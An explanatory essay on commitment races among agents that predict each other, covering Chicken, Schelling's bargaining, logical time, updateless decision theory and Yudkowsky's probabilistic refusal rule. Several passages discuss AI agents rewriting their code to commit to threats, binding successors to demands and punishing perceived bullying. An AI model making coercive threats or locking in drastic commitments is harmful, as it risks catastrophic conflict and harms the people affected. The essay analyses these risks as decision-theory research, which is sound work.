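# Commitment races in logical time between agents that model each other

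## Commitment, prediction and the order of reasoning

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before the other, so both commit sooner than is good for them jointly. A commitment is a choice that an agent fixes in advance and will carry out even if doing so later turns out to be against its interests. Familiar races take place in ordinary time, as when two negotiators each hurry to announce a position they cannot retreat from. But a race may also arise between agents that never see each other move, if each can work out what the other will do. The order that matters is then the order of their reasoning, which some theorists call logical time.

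Kokotajlo (2019) described the problem in general form in *The Commitment Races problem*, about ten years after people had begun to discuss it. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought enough to commit well. Others hold that sound reasoners would never reward such early commitments, or that an agent can decide early how it will use what it learns later.

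### The game of Chicken

The standard example is Chicken. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

An agent best-responds when it chooses the action with the highest payoff given what the other agent does. If Ben swerves, Ann's best response is to go straight, which gives her 3 instead of 2. If Ben goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her 1 instead of −10. The same holds for Ben. So there are two stable outcomes in which each driver's choice is certain, one favouring Ann and one favouring Ben, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which will occur.

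Now suppose that Ann gives probability *p* to Ben's going straight. Her expected payoff is 2 − *p* if she swerves and 3 − 13*p* if she goes straight. Going straight is therefore better for her only if *p* is below 1/12, which means she must be more than 11/12 confident that Ben will swerve.

Ann can improve her position by throwing her steering wheel out of the window where Ben can see it. She can now only go straight, so Ben gets 1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, and he swerves. Ann has done better by having fewer options, but Ben loses exactly what she gains, since the two payoffs add up to 4 whether both drivers swerve or only Ben does. If Ben throws out his wheel at the same moment, each of them ends up 12 points worse off than if both had swerved.

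The economist Thomas Schelling made this tactic central to the study of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose second chapter first appeared as the article *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he first had the underlying idea in graduate school, that power over an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. The 1956 article illustrates this with the sale of a house. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so simply insisting on the lower price may not convince the seller. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason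 to refuse any higher price, so the seller must either accept his offer or lose the sale.

This works only if the seller knows about the bet; otherwise the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. The third party must also be hard to reach, because the seller could otherwise offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling briefly sets aside the seller who is so enraged that he keeps the house out of spite, but that exception deserves more attention. Throwing out the wheel gets Ann 3 only because Ben best-responds, and she would crash against a driver who went straight anyway.

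The outcome also depends on when each side commits and when the other learns of it. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes a firm offer in those words wins, and the other can only accept. He then supposes that the two sides bargain by letter, and that each promise is binding once signed, although the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, each committing to a price that the other can no longer accept, and then there is no sale. A party may even have an advantage if the other side knows that messages cannot reach him, because no news of a rival commitment can deter him from making his own.

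### From seeing to predicting

Ben needs to see Ann throw her steering wheel out of the window only because he must find out what she will do, and any other way of finding out would work. Suppose Ann is a computer program and Ben has a copy of it. He runs the copy, finds that it goes straight whatever he does, and swerves. Ann gets her payoff of 3, as before.

It makes no difference whether the real Ann has moved yet. Ben might fix his choice on Monday and Ann hers on Tuesday, but the program gives the same result on both days, and Ben has already adapted to that result. This is why Kokotajlo warns that "first" and "later" in a commitment race do not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the other in the course of its own reasoning, and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

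*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) formalizes the substitution, with AI agents in mind, whose source code others may be able to read. It adds an option to an ordinary two-player game: one player, the simulator, can accept a deduction from its payoff to learn the other's actual move and best-respond to it. If the deduction is negative, so that the simulator earns a small subsidy, simulating is better than every other option. The game becomes one in which the simulated player commits and the simulator follows. With the payoffs above and Ben as simulator, Ann goes straight and gets 3, while Ben, despite having better information, gets only 1 plus his subsidy.

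A different example from Kovařík and colleagues shows that the ability to predict an opponent can leave a player worse off. One player, Col, has a move that is better for him whatever his opponent, Row, does. Without simulation, Col makes that move, Row responds to it, and the payoffs are 2 for Row and 1 for Col. When Row routinely simulates Col, Col has a reason to make his other move because he can count on Row to adapt to it. The payoffs are then 1 for Row, excluding any subsidy, and 2 for Col.

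Prediction can also help both sides. In the trust game that opens the paper, Alice has $100,000 in savings and must decide whether to let a company's AI manage it. Honest management would earn $50,000, which the two would split, but the company could have the AI take everything. Alice expects theft and declines, so nobody gains. If she can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is a better equilibrium in which the AI is honest 93% of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Simulation helps here because it lets the company make its good conduct visible in advance, whereas in Chicken the same visibility supports a threat.

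These results assume that the simulator always best-responds to what it finds, a restriction that Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge and would like to relax. They also assume that only one player can simulate the other, and that the simulated player either cannot tell that this has happened or cannot react to it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies the case in which the predicted agent has a source of randomness that the simulator cannot foresee, and notes that its results cover other forms of prediction besides simulation. The assumption of perfect prediction is less important for Chicken. With the payoffs in the table, Ben swerves if he thinks the chance of Ann's going straight is above one in twelve, so even a rather poor predictor will give way to a driver with a reputation for stubbornness.

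### Logical time

Logical time is an informal ordering of computations, in which one computation is later than another if its result depends on the other's result or on a prediction of it. The logically earlier of two agents is the one whose choice the other takes as given, even if it acts later by the clock. In the example with the copied program, Ann is logically earlier than Ben even though he moves on Monday and she moves on Tuesday.

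A chess player might consider moving her bishop, play out the likely continuation in her head, and see that she would lose in a few moves. She therefore leaves the bishop where it is. Her real move depends on how the imagined game went, so it is logically later than that game, even though the game never took place on the board and the losing position lay several moves in the future.

The other illustration is Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver will take him to town only if he will pay on arrival, but once there he will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces, and he judges from the man's face whether he will keep a promise to pay. The payment comes hours after Ekman's decision by the clock, but before it in logical time, because the decision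 depends on a prediction of the payment.

Ekman can make that prediction without running a copy of the hitchhiker. He has watched the faces of many people who kept or broke promises, and the hitchhiker's mind resembles theirs. The payment and Ekman's guess about it both depend on the regularity that links expressions to behaviour, so that regularity is logically earlier than either. Most predictions of other agents likewise rely on similar cases and general patterns, and they can be wrong.

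An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later than it in logical time. Being later is useful when the agent wants to avoid a bad surprise, but in Chicken an agent may prefer to be earlier, so that its opponent adapts to it.

The term "logical time" came up in a conference call among people interested in decision theory. Abram Demski, who explained it in writing in 2018, treats it as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. He does not want it defined formally, except through formal work on what depends on what in logic. His warning is fair, because mathematical truths do not happen one after another, and a program's output is fixed before anyone runs the program. When two agents predict each other, each seems to have to come later than the other, and it is not obvious whether that describes a loop or a mistake.

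### A bet on a coin and a bet on a digit

Predictors also create trouble for an agent that is alone with one of them. Omega, a stock character in these thought experiments, never lies and is very good at predicting what people would do. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first hears about the arrangement after the coin has come up heads. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with a prize of $10,000 and the agent paying on tails.

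Paying looks absurd at that point. The coin has landed, the $1,000 is out of reach, and the only thing left to decide is whether to be $100 poorer. Before the toss the sums came out differently:

- an agent that would pay on heads expects ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450;
- an agent that would refuse expects nothing.

If the agent had known about the bet in advance, it would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. This is the same device as Schelling's, but in the actual problem the agent had no time to sign such a contract.

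The conflict comes from updating. An agent's prior is the set of beliefs it holds before a given piece of learning or thinking. The prior gave each side of the coin a probability of one half, but an agent that updates on "heads" stops giving any weight to what happens on tails. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that seems best from the earlier prior, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might learn, and it follows that policy whatever it learns later. It knows that the coin came up heads, but it pays because paying on heads is part of the policy with the higher expected value. It therefore acts as if it had made the commitment that it never had the chance to make.

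Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. If its predictions are right with probability *q* for both payers and refusers, a payer expects 500*q* − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 500(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* is above 55%. The prior matters much more. A reader of Nesov's post proposed a second being that gives its prize only to people who would have refused Omega. Another reader calculated that if both beings' prizes are $1,000, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second being instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. How well an updateless agent does depends on how sensible its prior is, and it cannot correct a bad prior later without giving up some of its updatelessness.

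Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned the idea into the proposal now called updateless decision theory. Dai's agent is a program that compares what would follow from each output it could give. If its output were different, every other program that runs it or reliably computes the same thing would get the different output too, and Omega's prediction is one such computation. The agent's choice of what to do on heads therefore more or less determines what Omega predicts on tails, and the agent counts both effects when it chooses. Dai left open how an agent should estimate such effects when it cannot work them out in full.

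The missing piece was a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a computation will output. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the idea by asking for a quick answer to what the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is. The digit is fixed, and no experiment would help to find it. Someone who has not calculated it can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities about the same probability, and enough thinking alone would remove the uncertainty.

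Omega can base its bet on the trillionth digit of pi, which the agent has not calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $1,000, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Before calculating the digit, the agent again expects the policy of paying to be worth $450. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even.

Paying is harder to accept here than in the coin case because an even digit, unlike a coin toss, could never have come out differently. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) notes that someone who writes a decision program while still ignorant of the digit would probably want it to pay even when faced with a proof that the digit is even, but to the program itself this would look like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

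Omega also faces a difficulty if the digit is odd. It has to judge what the agent would have done after checking that the digit was even, but an agent that checks properly will find that it is odd. Omega could run the agent's program with the step that calculates the digit overwritten by the answer "even". Another method, which came out of the discussion under the 2012 post, is to compare proofs. Because any statement follows from a falsehood, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both vacuously true, and Omega would go by whichever has the shorter proof. However, each method builds a particular view of impossible cases into the bet. A more practical worry is that Omega may have known the digit all along and picked one that would cost the agent money. Letting a coin decide whether "even" or "odd" is the losing answer solves this problem.

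The example is useful for thinking about two agents that model each other because it treats calculation as a form of learning. An agent that expects Omega's offer, and knows that it will act on its latest beliefs, has a reason to commit before it works out the digit. It may have other uses for the digit, so simply not calculating it could put the agent at a disadvantage. In Chicken, each driver is uncertain about the result of the other's reasoning. Ben begins with logical uncertainty about what Ann's program does, and once he works it out, he is in the same position as if he had seen her throw her steering wheel out of the car. The argument that agents will race to commit early starts from this similarity between reasoning and observation.

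### Bargaining without contact

*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) defines acausal interactions as those in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. In acausal bargaining, each agent therefore acts on its model of the other. Two civilisations too far apart to exchange signals could bargain this way if each could do something at home that the other values. Each might do its part because it predicts that the other will do likewise. They would still have to arrive at the same terms, and one set of terms may suit one side much better than the other, as in Chicken. Neither could see the other make a commitment, punish the other afterwards or rely on a court to enforce a deal. A commitment could influence the other side only if the other side predicted it.

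Whether agents of this kind face a real race depends on three questions. The first and most basic is whether one agent's reasoning can come before the other's when each may be trying to predict the other. The second is how computing power affects the outcome. More computation lets an agent foresee more, including the crash that follows if both commit, but Ann's commitment exploits Ben's foresight. The third is whether a race that makes sense for two drivers on one road also makes sense for agents in different worlds, who must first guess whom they are bargaining with.

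## The case that agents will race to commit early in their reasoning

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* is about agents he calls consequentialists. He uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how their situation came about. When somebody threatens such an agent, it compares what will happen if it gives in with what will happen if it refuses, even if the other party created the choice out of malice. An agent that refuses because the demand is unjust, whatever the consequences, falls outside the definition. Kokotajlo rules out redescribing this agent as pursuing the consequence that justice is done, because such redescriptions would make everyone a consequentialist. He admits that the definition is still somewhat fuzzy.

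Kokotajlo calls consequentialists in this sense both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually hides both tendencies. A schoolchild who thinks only of consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money, because paying once would bring the bully back every day. But the tendencies reappear if a single encounter matters more than its effects on later ones.

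When two such agents, Ann and Ben, play Chicken, Ann wins if Ben discovers her commitment before he makes his own. But each learns about the other on its own timeline, so both may commit before either discovers the other's commitment. Each is then first on its own timeline, and they crash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, and both may bind their successors during that delay, just as Schelling's two correspondents may both sign before either letter arrives.

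### Why it can be dangerous to think about the other agent

So far the argument explains why an agent would like to commit before the other does. It doesn't yet explain why the agent should hurry its own thinking. The reason lies in what thinking about an opponent does to a best-responder:

1. Ann thinks about Ben, and may find out that he has committed to going straight.
2. If she finds this out, she swerves, because 1 is better than −10.
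3. Ben can foresee this. If he expects Ann to think about him, he has a reason to commit, since she will discover the commitment and give way.
4. Ann can foresee Ben's reasoning in turn. She therefore does better to fix her own choice before she thinks about him, in the hope that he will think about her.

Ben can go through the same steps with the names exchanged.

Ann can run into this problem without a copy of Ben's program, because even a rough guess about what he will do is a crude simulation of him. If she notices that drivers in Ben's position gain by committing early, she has evidence that Ben has committed. The four steps above are also reasoning about Ben, and if they raise her estimate of the chance that he is committed from one in twenty to one in five, she'll swerve. An agent that wants to avoid this has to stop reasoning while its opinions about the other are still vague, which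 may be after only a few moments' thought about the game.

She could try to think first and then disregard whatever weakens her position. But if she uses everything she has learned to choose what to disregard, Ben can still influence her through that choice. If she chooses without using what she has learned, she has in effect committed in advance. Some theorists still believe that an agent can decide early how it will use later knowledge.

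DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, describes the same incentive for AIs that bargain through programs. Bob can look up Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, which would help him make a demand compatible with hers. But Alice can include a clause that raises her demand if Bob has looked. She reasons that he probably looked in order to adapt to her, so he will probably concede. Bob foresees the clause, so he has to choose between looking, which avoids a conflict but probably gets him a worse deal, and committing without looking, which risks a conflict but gets him a better deal if Alice agrees. His choice depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and his chances in a conflict, and DiGiovanni does not conclude that a clash is inevitable.

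This version has the advantage of stating the belief that makes information harmful, which is that Bob expects Alice to demand more from someone who looks. DiGiovanni warns against replacing such an explanation with the slogan that Bob reasons as if he moved first in logical time. If Bob followed the slogan literally, he would also ignore offers that might help him. For example, Alice might propose that if their bargaining fails, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Bob may have reasons to be wary of the offer, but the mere fact that he would be responding to Alice's action is not one of them.

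### The odds at which committing pays

We can check the argument with the payoffs from the game of Chicken. Suppose Ben is either a responsive agent, which finds out or predicts Ann's choice and best-responds to it, or an agent that has already committed to going straight. Ann can commit to going straight, or wait and respond to what she finds. Assume that both swerve if both wait. Ann's payoffs are then as follows.

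| | Ben is responsive | Ben has committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann commits** | 3 | −10 |
| **Ann waits** | 2 | 1 |

Let *r* be the probability that Ben is responsive. The two options are worth:

- committing: 3*r* − 10(1 − *r*) = 13*r* − 10;
- waiting: 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*.

Committing is better when *r* is above 11/12, or about 92%. If Ann puts *r* at 0.95, committing is worth 2.35 to her and waiting is worth 1.95, so she commits. If Ben also thinks there is a 0.95 probability that Ann is responsive, he commits too, and each of them gets −10.

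Each agent chose the option with the higher expected value according to its own prior, so neither miscalculated. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) uses the distinction between what is best in expectation and what turns out best to answer a common argument that very capable agents would never fight. A fight leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but either side may still have been right to risk it.

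In ordinary Chicken, Ann also had to be 11/12 confident that Ben would swerve. The threshold is the same because in both cases she gains 1 by going straight if Ben gives way and loses 11 if he doesn't. As DiGiovanni (2023) points out, two agents who each avoid learning the other's demand are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each tried to commit first, so neither can adapt to the other's demand.

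The assumption about what happens when both agents wait makes little difference. If they let a fair coin decide who swerves, waiting against a responsive agent is still worth 2 on average. If each instead goes straight with probability 1/12, the threshold falls only to about 91%. How bad a crash is matters far more. If a crash is worth −*c* to Ann, committing is better for her only if *r* is above (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*). That is two thirds if she loses 1 point in a crash, and just over 99% if she loses 100. So an agent with little to lose from a conflict will commit on much weaker evidence than one with a lot to lose.

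### Where the confidence could come from

Both drivers in the example believed that the other would probably yield, and both were wrong. Any two agents could occasionally make this mistake. But if the argument for committing convinced every agent, almost all of them would be committed, *r* would be close to zero, and waiting would be much better. If agents knew what share of the others had committed and chose accordingly, that share would settle at one in twelve. Committing and waiting would then each be worth about 1.92, and two agents meeting at random would crash once in 144 encounters. Most encounters would end in a crash only if most agents were much too confident that others would yield.

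Game theorists often assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best one against what the others actually do. Agents with accurate enough beliefs about each other would avoid most crashes, but DiGiovanni's 2026 essay gives several reasons to doubt that AI bargainers would have such beliefs. The bargainers have an incentive not to gather the information that would make their beliefs accurate. Alice can study Bob's past decisions, but he may have made them when less was at stake, and based on beliefs about other agents that he has since revised. She can also ask what she would do in his place. This works if they reason alike, but rational agents may fall into several clusters, with each agent able to predict only the others in its own cluster.

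These are good reasons to expect errors, but weaker reasons to expect agents to overestimate the chance that the other will yield, which is the error a race requires. An agent that finds the other hard to predict should not normally be more than 92% sure that it will yield, and below that figure the agent does better to wait. The danger is greatest when an agent has a specific reason for confidence, such as a long record of opponents who gave way. It is also considerable when a crash does little harm to one side, since moderate confidence is then enough for that side to commit.

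### Whether the other agent would notice

The calculation also assumes that a responsive Ben would discover Ann's commitment. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined a similar assumption in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), well before the debate about commitment races. He discusses a rule under which players judge each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent correctly foresaw it. In Chicken, going straight is worth 3 to Ann if Ben foresees it, because he swerves, while swerving is worth 1, because he goes straight. Ann therefore goes straight. Ben follows the same rule, and they crash. Gibbard and Edward McClennen, the philosopher he is replying to, agree that the rule is unreasonable, since both players act as if they were choosing first when neither is.

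The rule may look sound because the sentence "if I go straight, he expects me to go straight" has two meanings. Ann can accept it as a statement about evidence. If she and Ben are both rational and both know this, then once she learns that she will go straight, she can infer that he has probably foreseen it. But that doesn't establish the second meaning, that if she were to go straight, he would have foreseen it.

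Gibbard illustrates the difference with an addition problem. Someone who is reliable at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by choosing the correct total from a list. She can reasonably think that if she is going to arrive at $130, the total is $130. But it would be foolish to mark $130 to get the extra $5, because the total is $125 whatever she marks, and a wrong answer would leave her with nothing.

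The race to commit requires more than the statement about evidence. Ann's commitment must also affect what Ben expects. If he runs a copy of her program, he'll find any commitment she has built into it. But her commitment won't affect his expectations if he has stopped trying to find out what she'll do, or if he relies on a general view of how rational drivers behave, which he'll hold even if she is an exception. So *r* must be the probability that Ben would discover this particular commitment and yield to it, which may be much lower than the probability that he is the sort of agent who yields.

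### The value of thinking for longer

One natural objection is that a sensible agent would value its flexibility too highly to commit in a hurry, since a commitment gives up options whose worth the agent may not yet be able to judge. Humans hesitate to swear oaths even though they can break them if they accept some damage to their reputation, so an agent that could truly bind itself ought to hesitate more.

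Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh the benefit of committing against the benefit of learning more, but claims that the wish to influence others makes them stop thinking much sooner than they otherwise would. The size of this effect depends on the game. Suppose that further thought would bring Ann an additional benefit *v*, which she loses if she commits now. Committing is then better only if 12*r* − 11 is greater than *v*. That difference is only 0.4 at *r* = 0.95 and 1 if she is certain that Ben will yield, so any benefit above 1 would keep her from committing. But if two agents are dividing $10, and each expects $5 from waiting and $9 from being first, an agent that is certain its opponent is responsive gives up $4 by waiting. The objection from flexibility is therefore weaker the more an agent gains by moving first.

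Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot grow, or stopping the game and taking the larger share. Passing corresponds to thinking for longer, which benefits both players, and stopping corresponds to committing. In a version with four turns, the player who stops gets 4 on the first turn, 8 on the second, 16 on the third and 32 on the fourth, and the other player gets a quarter as much. If nobody stops, Ann, who moves first, gets 64 and Ben gets 16. But on the last turn Ben would rather stop and take 32. Ann can foresee this, so she would stop on the third turn and take 16 instead of the 8 he would leave her. The same reasoning works back to the first turn, where Ann takes 4 and leaves Ben with 1.

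The analogy with the centipede game explains how agents can end a process from which they would all gain if it continued. But a player who stops the game is sure of the larger share, whereas an agent that commits may find that the other has done the same. The players can also see each other pass, and they know which turn is the last. Without a known last turn, agents have nowhere to start reasoning backwards. The analogy therefore makes it plausible that agents would commit too soon, but it doesn't show that they would commit almost at once.

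Committing too soon can be disastrous even for agents that only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

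Two reasonable ideas of fairness, such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, can differ a good deal. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 coins, but Ben has no use for more than 50, and neither gets any coins unless they agree. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for Ann and 50 for Ben, so Ann gets about 67 coins and Ben about 33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, together they claim 117 coins. Each regards the other's claim as bullying and has committed to punishing it. If either had thought a little longer before committing, they might have realised that there was another reasonable idea of fairness and allowed for it.

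Even a capable agent may not foresee this problem in time to choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo argues that the agent chooses under pressure to be early, so it may be less wise at that moment than it will be later, or than people already are in some relevant respect.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) denies that agents are under pressure to commit early (ASI is artificial superintelligence). According to the post, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it doesn't simulate the other side before it commits. The post recognises only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. The agent must commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before it has spent so much computation on its decision that others can no longer work out what it decided.

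*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how an agent can partly protect itself against others' early demands by closing the channel through which it would learn of them. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet prove to others that she is bound by it. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, but only if he expects it to influence her. By closing her channel, she tries to show him that it can't. She can also make a partial commitment early, such as never to accept less than half, and leave the details until she has thought more. But Bob may close his own channel too, and then neither learns of the other's demands in time to adapt.

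An agent can also close a channel to a server more easily than it can avoid thinking about a subject. A bargainer who wants to choose a good demand has to consider what others are likely to accept, which is already a rough prediction of them. A note added to the 2025 post the day after publication acknowledges this worry, saying that the solution depends on both sides settling their commitments without accidentally imagining each other too accurately. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later added another note about a potentially fatal flaw involving the exceptions that an agent might write into its commitment.

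### Commitments with exceptions

Agents can also make conditional commitments, which fall between an unconditional demand and no commitment. Ann could commit to going straight unless she learns certain things, so she wouldn't be bound by a choice she made in ignorance. Others would also have a reason to correct her mistakes, since new information could change what she does.

Kokotajlo replies that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and that Ann has to decide which conditions to include. She may take a long time to think of the right exceptions, and meanwhile she may realise that a certain type of agent will threaten her whatever she commits to. If she is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, she will make an exception for that type, and so give in to it. Searching for exceptions therefore exposes her to the influence she was trying to avoid by committing early.

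The most obvious exception is for Ann to commit to going straight unless Ben has committed to going straight. She will then avoid crashing into any driver whose commitment she discovers, but only by swerving. If Ben foresees the exception, he commits, and Ann does no better than an agent that simply waits.

Much the same happens in DiGiovanni's 2026 essay when Bob tries to avoid conflict without looking at Alice's program. He writes a program that starts with an ambitious demand and lowers it if the two demands are incompatible. Alice then has an incentive to demand more from any program that does this. If Bob expects this and is willing to risk a conflict, he may choose a program that never backs down.

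A narrower exception looks more promising. Ann could yield only to drivers who committed before they could know that she would make the exception. Nobody could exploit it deliberately, because anyone who committed in order to benefit from it would be disqualified. It would also spare Ann a crash with drivers she could not have influenced anyway. The 2025 post raises a concern about this exception. If it is reasonable for Ann, it is reasonable for others, and then agents that commit early benefit from their ignorance. An agent can't commit for that reason without losing the benefit, but agents that happen to commit early are still rewarded, so the race may return.

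Some conditional commitments may still work, but this reply shows that an exception has one effect on agents whose commitments are already fixed and another on agents who are still deciding. Ann needs to know something about both groups before she can tell whether an exception is worth making, and finding out takes the kind of thought that the race discourages.

### Whether real agents would behave this way

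People make threats, give in to them and fight damaging battles, but most dealings in modern societies involve none of these. Kokotajlo considers the objection that AIs would be equally restrained, and lists several ways they might differ from people. An AI could make a drastic commitment by having its code altered, whereas a person can rarely choose to become resolved for life. Others could verify the AI's commitment more easily, especially if they could predict its reasoning. Some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than people are. Reputation might restrain them less, partly because their threats could be more devastating and partly because they might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. Even among people, brutal threats are more common where there is no effective authority.

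Most of these differences make commitments easier or more effective, but they don't establish that the agents would be consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. Kokotajlo suggests that developers might build such agents deliberately, because best-responding is what standard theories of rational choice recommend, or that an AI might start best-responding early in its development and be caught in a race before it had learned anything better. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and so be unable to harm anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

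Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them. DiGiovanni (2023) expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. Both regard the risk as serious, though neither predicts that most encounters will end badly. The size of the risk depends heavily on how many agents would yield to an early commitment, and some theorists think sound reasoners would not.

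## The case that sound reasoners give early commitments no reward

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, thinks that commitment races happen only among agents who respond foolishly when somebody looks committed. Ben gains by throwing out his steering wheel because Ann then swerves. If drivers like Ann didn't swerve reliably enough to make this worthwhile, nobody would have a reason to throw out a wheel or to hurry to do it first.

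Ann could deny Ben any reward by never swerving for a committed driver, but she would then crash into everyone who had committed anyway. Yudkowsky suggests that she refuse to swerve only some of the time, just often enough that Ben gains nothing by committing.

### Refusing just often enough

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky describes a game in which two players can divide $10. They play only once. Ben proposes a division, and Ann accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, neither gets anything. If Ann is a best-responder, she accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, so Ben offers her $1 and keeps $9.

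Suppose instead that Ann considers $5 each to be fair. If she accepted every offer, Ben would offer her as little as he could. If she refused every offer below $5, they would both get nothing over a one-cent disagreement when Ben honestly believed that her fair share was $4.99. So she always accepts $5 or more, and she accepts a lower offer with a probability that makes Ben's expected payoff slightly less than $5. If he demands $6 for himself, that probability is just under 5/6, because 5/6 of $6 is $5.

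If Ben demands more than his fair share of $5, Yudkowsky's formula for the probability of accepting is (5/*d*)¹·⁰¹, where *d* is the total number of dollars Ben demands for himself. Without the exponent, Ben would expect $5 however much more he demanded, so he would have no reason to prefer the fair division. The exponent makes his expected gain fall slightly with every extra dollar he demands.

| Ben demands | Ann accepts | Ben expects | Ann expects |
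|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% of the time | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% of the time | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The rule also costs Ann money. A best-responder who faces a demand for $6 takes the remaining $4, but Ann gets about $3.33 on average because roughly one deal in six falls through. If Ben demands $9, almost half of the deals fail, and she averages 55 cents instead of $1. She loses this money only if Ben makes an unfair demand, and if he has predicted her rule, he does best to offer her $5. Committing to the $6 demand earlier doesn't help him, because her probability of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

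Ann can use the same approach if she makes the offer and Ben has vowed to accept no less than $9. She could, for example, offer him $9 half of the time and $1 otherwise. He refuses the $1, so he gets $4.50 on average, which is less than the $5 he could have settled for.

A bargain is efficient if neither side could get more without the other getting less. Stuart Armstrong proved that no method of bargaining can always reach an efficient outcome and also give the parties no reason to lie about what they want. Some waste is therefore unavoidable, and Yudkowsky later designed the rule to remove the reward for exaggerated claims while giving up as little efficiency as possible.

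The rule would make the disaster Kokotajlo imagined, in which two AIs with different ideas of fairness have each committed to punishing the other, less severe. In the example of the 100 coins, of which Ben can use only 50, Ann's standard gives her about 67 coins and Ben's gives her 50. If she proposes 67 for herself, Ben accepts with probability just under three quarters, so she expects slightly less than 50 coins and he expects about 25. They get nothing about a quarter of the time, which is bad but much better than a war both have committed to fight. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises an earlier version of Yudkowsky's idea, assigning each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

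### Refusing a committed driver

Yudkowsky expects the correct reasoning to carry over to every game of this kind. In Chicken, the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve and get 2. Suppose that Ben has committed to going straight, and Ann goes straight with probability *x*. Their expected payoffs are:

- Ben: 3(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 3 − 13*x*;
- Ann: (1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 1 − 11*x*.

Ben's payoff falls to the fair value of 2 when *x* is 1/13. If Ann goes straight slightly more often than that, he would have done better not to commit. Her payoff falls from 1, which she would get by always swerving, to about 0.15.

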